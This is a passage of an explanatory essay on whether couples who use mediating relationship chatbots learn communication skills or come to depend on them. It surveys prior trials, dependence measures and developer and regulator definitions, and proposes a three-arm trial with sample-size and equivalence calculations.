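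Vowels and colleagues suggest that the two sessions may have done equally well because both had people think carefully about a conflict. A sheet of writing prompts doesn't listen, sympathise or reply, and there is little in it to become attached to. If both sessions did help, it is more plausible that couples can do without a chatbot, because anyone can ask how a neutral outsider would see an argument. The makers of a relationship chatbot would then need to show that it does more than a good list of questions.

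The participants were mostly satisfied with their relationships, which left little room for improvement. A chatbot's ability to respond might matter more over many sessions or for couples in serious trouble. The analysis also left out people who didn't complete their session, so it provides little evidence of how well either approach would work for people who lose interest.

### Getting couples to practise at all

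A list of good questions helps only couples who use it, and couples often abandon self-help. OurRelationship is an online course adapted from couple therapy, with films of couples in difficulty, tailored feedback and exercises. It usually includes four 15-minute calls with a coach. Doss, Roddy and Rothman (2019), in *Completion of a Stand‐Alone Versus Coach‐Supported Trial of a Web‐Based Program*, offered it to 529 couples with no coach and compared them with couples from an earlier trial. Hatch, Lobaina and Doss (2021), in *Optimizing Coaching During Web-Based Relationship Education for Low-Income Couples*, report completion rates of about 6% with no coach, 36% with one call and 66% with four.

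In *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?*, Erdem, Kafescioğlu and Başer (2026) describe reliance on coaches as a critical limitation of such courses. They also cite research that attributes the coaches' benefit to accountability and encouragement, not clinical skill. If that is right, couples might not need a human, because software might provide both.

A later trial suggests that it can. In *A randomized controlled trial of the online OurRelationship program* (2023), researchers randomly assigned 740 low-income couples to different levels of support or to a waiting list. Of the couples with full coaching, 65% completed the course, compared with 59% of those who received only automated emails tailored to the couple. Relative to the waiting list, relationship satisfaction improved by 0.46 standard deviations with full coaching and 0.40 with emails, with no reliable difference between the two. The 6%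 figure is therefore a poor estimate of what couples do without a human. Some of the gap between 6% and 59% may reflect who signed up for each trial, but it also suggests that regular prompting matters a great deal.

Results from after the courses ended suggest that couples won't always need prompting and could outgrow the chatbot. In the 2023 trial, couples who had received only emails continued to improve over the next four months. Hatch and colleagues also describe a trial of OurRelationship with 300 couples in which the gains lasted at least a year. Couples who took ePREP, an online course that teaches techniques such as taking a time-out, kept their gains for 10 to 12 months. Prompting may be essential for getting people through the practice but much less important afterwards.

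These courses are the best reason to think that couples can keep what software has taught them, although the evidence comes from partners' own reports, not recordings of their conversations. Unlike a mediating chatbot, the courses also leave couples to practice on their own, which probably matters. OurRelationship and ePREP end after six to ten hours of material. Couples do most of their talking outside the course, so from the first week they have to try what they have learned without help. Noora's users also had to do this, because the program never joined their conversations with other people. A chatbot that joins every serious conversation gives a couple far less unaided practice, and neither Echo nor SpeakSoftly has a set end point.

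There is no known test of how couples talk unaided after repeated sessions with a mediating chatbot. Researchers would need to withdraw the chatbot and record what couples say to each other. For now, the case that partners keep the skill depends on evidence from courses that end and from people who practised for conversations with strangers.

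## Measures and a trial that would tell the outcomes apart

Recordings of couples talking without the chatbot would show how well partners can support each other, but not whom Nadia tells when she gets bad news on a Wednesday afternoon, or whether Tom joins the Sunday chat because he likes it or to avoid feeling guilty. Researchers need several measures because each can mislead on its own.

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
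| --- | --- | --- |
| Motives for talking to the partner and for using the chatbot, scored separately | Whether each habit is willing or pressured | Someone can use the chatbot willingly and still be unable to manage without it |
| Emotional reliance on the partner and on the chatbot | Whether one rises while the other falls | People predict what they would do, and may be wrong |
| Need satisfaction from the partner and from the chatbot | Where people feel free, capable and cared for | A pleasant chatbot can score well while nothing improves at home |
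| Who hears important news first | Where people take good and bad news in practice | The partner may just have been asleep or at work |
| Liking and wanting | Whether the pull of the chatbot grows as the pleasure fades | Someone may miss the partner's attention and say they miss the chatbot |
| Partner reports | Whether the other person feels understood | Partners can't report a worry they never heard about |
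| Usage logs | How often people open the chatbot, and whether alone or together | Low use can mean success or boredom, and logs miss other assistants |
| Scales of AI dependence | Distress without AI and a feeling of relying on it too much | They look for signs of addiction, and most people score near the bottom |
| Unaided conversation test | What partners can do for each other without help | Researchers arrange the conversation, so it can't show whether the couple would have started one |

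### Asking about the partner and the chatbot separately

A trial would need a second version of the Echo study's motives scale for why people open the chatbot, with answers such as "because I value what we get from it" and "because my partner is upset if I refuse". Each person would then have a willing score and a pressured score for each habit. Researchers should keep the two partners' scores separate, since the couple's average could hide Tom's reluctance if Nadia is enthusiastic.

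Ryan and colleagues' questionnaire on emotional reliance would need very little change. People would fill it in separately for their partner, the chatbot, a close friend and "no one", giving a score for each. In the original study, students' scores varied depending on whom they were rating, averaging 4.36 out of 5 for their best friend, 3.24 for their father and 2.15 for "no one".

In the same data, students who relied more on one person also tended to rely somewhat more on the others, with correlations between .13 and .58 for every pair. Some of this may come from a habit of giving high ratings, but it suggests that people don't normally rely on one person at another's expense. A trial would therefore show substitution only if the partner's score fell as the chatbot's rose.

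Researchers could track disclosure by sending participants a short message each evening asking what the day's most important event was, who heard about it first, and whether their partner has heard since. If Nadia told the chatbot at noon and her partner Tom at six, she may have been rehearsing the conversation with him. If Tom still hasn't heard by the weekend, he has lost the chance to respond.

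Tom can't report that loss himself, but researchers could ask Nadia what worried her most this week, ask Tom what he thinks worried her most, and compare the answers. If Tom's guesses got worse over eight weeks, that would be an early sign of substitution, even if both partners were content. Neither partner should see the other's answers, because some people have good reasons to keep a worry private.

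Researchers could measure liking and wanting by asking couples Kirk and colleagues' questions about enjoyment and sadness at parting. The question about sadness would need two versions, one about missing the chatbot and one about missing the time with each other. Researchers could also switch the chatbot off, leave its icon on people's phones, and count how often each partner taps it.

### Scales of AI dependence

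Existing scales measure how far people agree with statements such as "I rely too much on AI chatbots" and "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots". *Always Want to Use it for Everything* reports that even young adults who felt dependent mostly disagreed with such statements, though less strongly than others did. Their median answer on always needing chatbots to be available was 2.5 out of 5, against 1 for everyone else. A trial could therefore use the scales to compare arms, but shouldn't use a cut-off score to count dependent people.

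Low scores are a problem even when comparing arms. After a week of using ChatGPT, participants in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues averaged 1.45 on a 1-to-5 scale of emotional dependence. If almost everybody starts at the bottom, a few people with severe problems can determine the average, and the scale may miss milder changes in the rest.

Researchers could add a few questions based on how young adults described dependence. Couples could report how often they check with the chatbot before answering their partner, and whether starting a serious conversation without it has become harder. Researchers should also ask how much their use has grown. People who felt dependent typically said their use had increased a lot since they started, while the others said it had increased a little.

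### How developers and regulators define emotional reliance

OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" in almost the opposite sense from Ryan and colleagues, who regard it as usually healthy. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the worrying kind of use as "exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships", well-being or obligations. A survey that used the phrase without defining it would be very hard to interpret.

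OpenAI's definition describes substitution quite well, because it includes what other people lose. But "exclusive" is a strict criterion. Nadia wouldn't meet it if she told the chatbot about her mother's illness and told Tom about everything else. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment, and warned that the figure could change substantially as its methods improve. The estimate comes from conversations with ChatGPT, where someone who has quietly stopped telling their husband things is harder to detect than someone who writes that they prefer ChatGPT to people.

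The company's safety tests instead measure how well the model replies. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an automated grader rated 97% of the updated GPT-5's replies acceptable, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians who rated replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of emotional reliance for users under 18, and states that with users of any age the model "should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships". The rule is sensible, and a company can check whether a model follows it before release. But a couple could come to depend on a mediator that never encouraged them to, simply because it mediated well.

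Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a standard closer to self-determination theory. In a January 2026 document on how Claude should behave, the company accepts forms of reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their own abilities. A couple who like their Sunday chats would pass this test, but a couple who told the chatbot they wanted to get better at talking could reasonably object if it kept doing the work for them.

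China's binding rules for companies on dependence took effect on 15 July 2026, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. They cover services that imitate human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Providers may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage their real relationships. They also may not design a service to replace social interaction. A mediator that talks like a best friend every week would probably be covered, while one that reads out questions in a neutral voice might not be.

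The rules prohibit damage to relationships, but they don't require providers to measure it. In City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation of the rules, the required contents of a safety assessment include the number of users, their ages and the time they spend on the service, but not their relationships. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must also remind people to watch their time. The median full-support chat with Echo lasted under 80 minutes, so a typical chat would have ended before the reminder appeared.

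### Why usage, closeness and satisfaction can't decide the matter

Usage time is an ambiguous measure, which regulators probably ask about because companies already record it. A couple who go from four chats a month to none may have learned to talk without the chatbot, grown bored with it, or given up on serious conversations altogether. Heavy use is just as ambiguous. Fang and colleagues cite research on online games in which deeply involved players did better than lonely people who played more casually.

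Ratings of closeness have a different weakness. They rise after a good conversation whether the partners or the chatbot made it good, as they would after Nadia and Tom's Thursday conversations. Collecting ratings on random evenings would help, but it wouldn't show how well a couple could talk without the chatbot.

Satisfaction ratings mostly measure how much people like a chatbot's replies. People rate replies higher when the replies flatter them, and they are poor judges of how supportive they themselves have been. A couple can also be sincerely satisfied with a chatbot without having learned anything from it.

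A couple who have learned a great deal and a couple who can't talk without help could both use the chatbot weekly, feel close and recommend it to friends. To tell these couples apart, researchers have to take the chatbot away and see how well each talks without it.

### A trial with three arms

A trial could randomly assign couples to one of three ways of spending the same eight weeks:

- **Chatbot with fading.** A mediating chatbot gives full help at first and then gradually less.
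- **Chatbot without fading.** The same chatbot gives full help throughout.
- **Printed question cards.** Couples get the same questions on paper, along with the same requests to respond supportively to each other.

Every couple would hold one 45-minute session a week, for a total of six hours. Equal time avoids a problem in the Echo study, where sessions were much longer in one arm.

In the fading arm, the chatbot would start by asking the question, prompting each partner to respond, and suggesting what a supportive reply might cover. It would drop the suggestions in week 3. From week 5 it would ask the question and then wait, stepping in only if one partner had said something personal and the other hadn't responded. In the last two weeks the couple would choose their own question, and the chatbot would speak only if they called it. This fixed schedule is cruder than adjusting to how each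 couple is doing, as a good tutor would, but it ensures that every couple in this arm has the help withdrawn.

Comparing chatbot users with card users shows what the chatbot adds to a good question. If card users do as well as chatbot users at the end, most of the benefit probably came from sitting down to talk. Fang and colleagues had no arm without a chatbot, and acknowledge that holidays or the season could have changed how much their participants socialised. The card arm controls for such effects when comparing the chatbot with the cards, but showing that weekly sessions of any kind help would take a fourth arm, in which couples wait to start.

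After week 8, the researchers would switch off the chatbot and take back the cards for four weeks. They couldn't realistically stop couples from using a general assistant, so they should ask about it every week. A couple who start using ChatGPT as a mediator in week 9 haven't really gone without a chatbot, but their decision to start is good evidence that they want one.

Couples would record unaided conversations at weeks 0, 8 and 12. In one, each partner would talk about a worry that isn't the other's fault, and in another they would discuss a disagreement. Raters would score how well each partner supported the other, from 0 to 3. They must not know which arm a couple is in or which week a recording comes from, so someone would have to edit out remarks about chatbots and cards first. The raters should be human so that a model isn't scoring behavior it taught.

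At week 8, each couple would also record a conversation with help, with both chatbot arms using the full version. Half of the couples would have the aided conversation before the unaided one. The chatbot should work by voice, so that couples talk in both conversations. The researchers would cut its voice from the recording before the raters heard the conversation. The *gap* is the difference between the aided and unaided scores, and it measures how much worse the partners do without the chatbot.

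Before enrolling a couple, the researchers should speak to each partner alone. They should exclude couples in which one partner is afraid of the other, because encouraging that partner to disclose more could put them in danger.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are fictional. They are average support scores on the scale from 0 to 3.

| | Chatbot with fading | Chatbot without fading |
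| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaided, week 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| With the chatbot, week 8 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Unaided, week 8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| **Gap at week 8** | **0.2** | **0.8** |
| Unaided, week 12 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

A study that recorded couples only while the chatbot was running would make the version without fading look better, because its couples score 2.1 and those in the fading arm score 1.9. But when the chatbot is off, the couples without fading lose 0.8 points and are hardly better than when they started. The couples in the fading arm lose only 0.2 points. Without the chatbot, they still score 0.5 points higher than when they started, and most of that improvement remains a month later.

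The gap is informative only alongside the score from week 0. A useless chatbot would leave couples at 1.2 both with and without it, a gap of zero even though they had not improved. A very good one might take them to 2.8 with help and 2.0 without. The gap would again be 0.8, but these couples would have learned more than any in the table.

A gap of 0.8 can also mean different things depending on whom the partners rely on and why they use the chatbot.

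| Outcome | Unaided conversation | Reliance | Motive for using the chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning | Better than at week 0, with a small gap, and still better at week 12 | Steady or rising on the partner, low or falling on the chatbot | Either kind, though willing users will probably practise more |
| Substitution | Any gap | Rising on the chatbot, falling on the partner | Either kind, and often willing |
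| Willing continued reliance | Large gap, but no worse than at week 0 | High on the chatbot, steady or rising on the partner | Mostly willing in both partners |
| Controlled dependence | Large gap | High on the chatbot | Guilt, pressure or distress, perhaps with wanting up and liking down |

Suppose three couples all have a gap of 0.8, and all now score 3.5 out of 5 for reliance on the chatbot. In the first couple, reliance on the partner has dropped from 4.2 to 3.4, and the partners tell the chatbot their news before they tell each other, so this looks like substitution. In the second, reliance on the partner is still 4.2 and both partners say they value the sessions, so they are relying on the chatbot willingly. The third couple has the same reliance scores as the second, but one partner dreads the sessions and the other panics if they miss one, which is controlled dependence. A usage log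 might not distinguish these couples, because it could show the same hour every week for all three.

The unaided test can miss substitution entirely. Partners who take most of their worries to the chatbot now rarely discuss them with each other at home, but they may still be kind and attentive when a researcher sits them down together, and so show almost no gap. The evening messages about who heard the news detect this change better.

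Many couples will show a mix of outcomes. They may have learned something and still like using the chatbot, or one partner may be willing and the other not. An average gap of 0.8 could come from half the couples having no gap and half having a gap of 1.6, so the researchers should publish the spread as well as the average.

Random assignment would show whether fading changed how couples talk. It couldn't establish whether using the chatbot willingly protected anyone, because couples' motives aren't randomly assigned, and those who use it willingly may have been happier from the start.

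### How many couples the trial needs

The main comparison would be the unaided score at week 12 with and without fading. Researchers first have to decide how small a difference they want to detect. A common target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding a difference of that size if it exists. To detect 0.4 standard deviations with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of people in each arm is

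n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.4² = 98

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power.

This formula is only correct if partners' scores are independent. If they correlate at 0.3, researchers have to multiply the number of people in each arm by 1 + 0.3. That gives about 128 people, or 64 couples, per arm and 192 couples in all.

Jiang and colleagues had 12 couples per arm. By the same calculation, a study that size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which would be a very large effect for a few hours of conversation. Recruiting 192 couples is ambitious but realistic, since one trial of OurRelationship enrolled 740.

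Some couples will drop out, but researchers can make the comparison more precise by using the week 0 recordings to adjust for how well each couple talked at the start. If scores at weeks 0 and 12 correlate at 0.5, this adjustment reduces the number of couples needed by about a quarter, which would roughly make up for a quarter of the couples dropping out.

The bigger risk is that the true effect is smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. Both chatbot arms get a good deal of help, so fading alone may make less difference. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take four times as many couples, or about 255 per arm.

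### Showing that couples don't depend on the chatbot

A small trial often fails to find a difference that exists, so a company that ran one and found no significant difference between conversations with and without its chatbot would be wrong to announce that the product creates no dependence. The fewer couples the company recruited, the easier it would be to get that reassuring result.

To support such a claim, researchers need an *equivalence test*. They decide in advance on the largest gap that would be too small to matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. They do this by calculating a 90% confidence interval for the gap and seeing whether all of it falls within that limit in both directions.

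If the limit is 0.3 points and individual gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval around the fictional gap of 0.2 runs from about 0.12 to 0.28 with 64 couples. The whole interval is below 0.3, so the researchers can say that any remaining dependence, in the sense of doing worse without the chatbot, is small on average. With 12 couples, the interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.41. The usual test would find no significant gap, but the true gap could be twice the observed one.

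The gap in the larger trial is also clearly above zero, but a gap can be real and still too small to matter.

Setting the limit takes judgment, and a company would have an incentive to choose a generous one. The researchers would do better to play pairs of recordings to other couples before the trial and set the limit at the smallest difference in scores that listeners notice. They should then publish the limit before they collect any results.

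Showing that two arms are equivalent can take even more people. Suppose a company wants to show that couples talk as well on their own after using its version without fading as after using the version with fading. To rule out a difference of 0.4 standard deviations with 80% power, it would need about 70 couples per arm if the two versions were truly equal. Ruling out a difference of 0.2 would take about 280 per arm.

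Passing the test would not rule out the other kinds of dependence. A couple could talk equally well without the chatbot but feel miserable about losing it, so researchers would need to set a limit for distress too. Some people could also be harmed even if the average result were good.

### Would the test condemn spectacles?

One could object that the trial penalises a chatbot for being useful, since the more it helps, the bigger the gap between how couples do with it and without it. Similarly, people who wear spectacles do badly in an eye test without them, but this doesn't show that spectacles are harmful.

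This is right about the gap, which measures dependence but can't show by itself that the dependence is bad. Willing continued reliance is therefore a separate outcome, and a couple in that position needn't change anything. But the trial could also reveal a harm that spectacles don't normally cause. Taking off your spectacles leaves you with roughly the eyesight you would have had anyway. If couples who started at 1.2 later scored 0.9 without the chatbot, and card users didn't get worse, the chatbot would have weakened a skill the couples already had.

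Unlike spectacles, a chatbot can also replace a conversation with a spouse. Someone who tells it about a frightening letter from the bank may then feel no need to mention the letter at dinner. People wear spectacles all day, whereas a chatbot is off for most of it. Opticians don't usually promise that their customers will eventually see without help, but Jiang and colleagues hope that couples will outgrow Echo. An unaided test is a fair way to check whether they do.

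The comparison with spectacles fits some people. Someone who struggles to find words after a stroke may want a chatbot's help in every serious conversation for the rest of their life, and withdrawing it to build their skills would be unkind. Gradually withdrawing the help is appropriate only if the couple want to manage without it and have a reasonable chance of doing so.

At the end of the trial, researchers could help couples decide for themselves by playing them their two conversations from week 8 and asking whether they'd be happy to keep using the chatbot as before. This would apply Anthropic's standard in practice, since people can't endorse, on reflection, their reliance on the chatbot if they don't know what they do differently without it. Some couples would hear themselves talking much less kindly without the chatbot and decide they are glad to have it. Others might ask for the version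 that fades.
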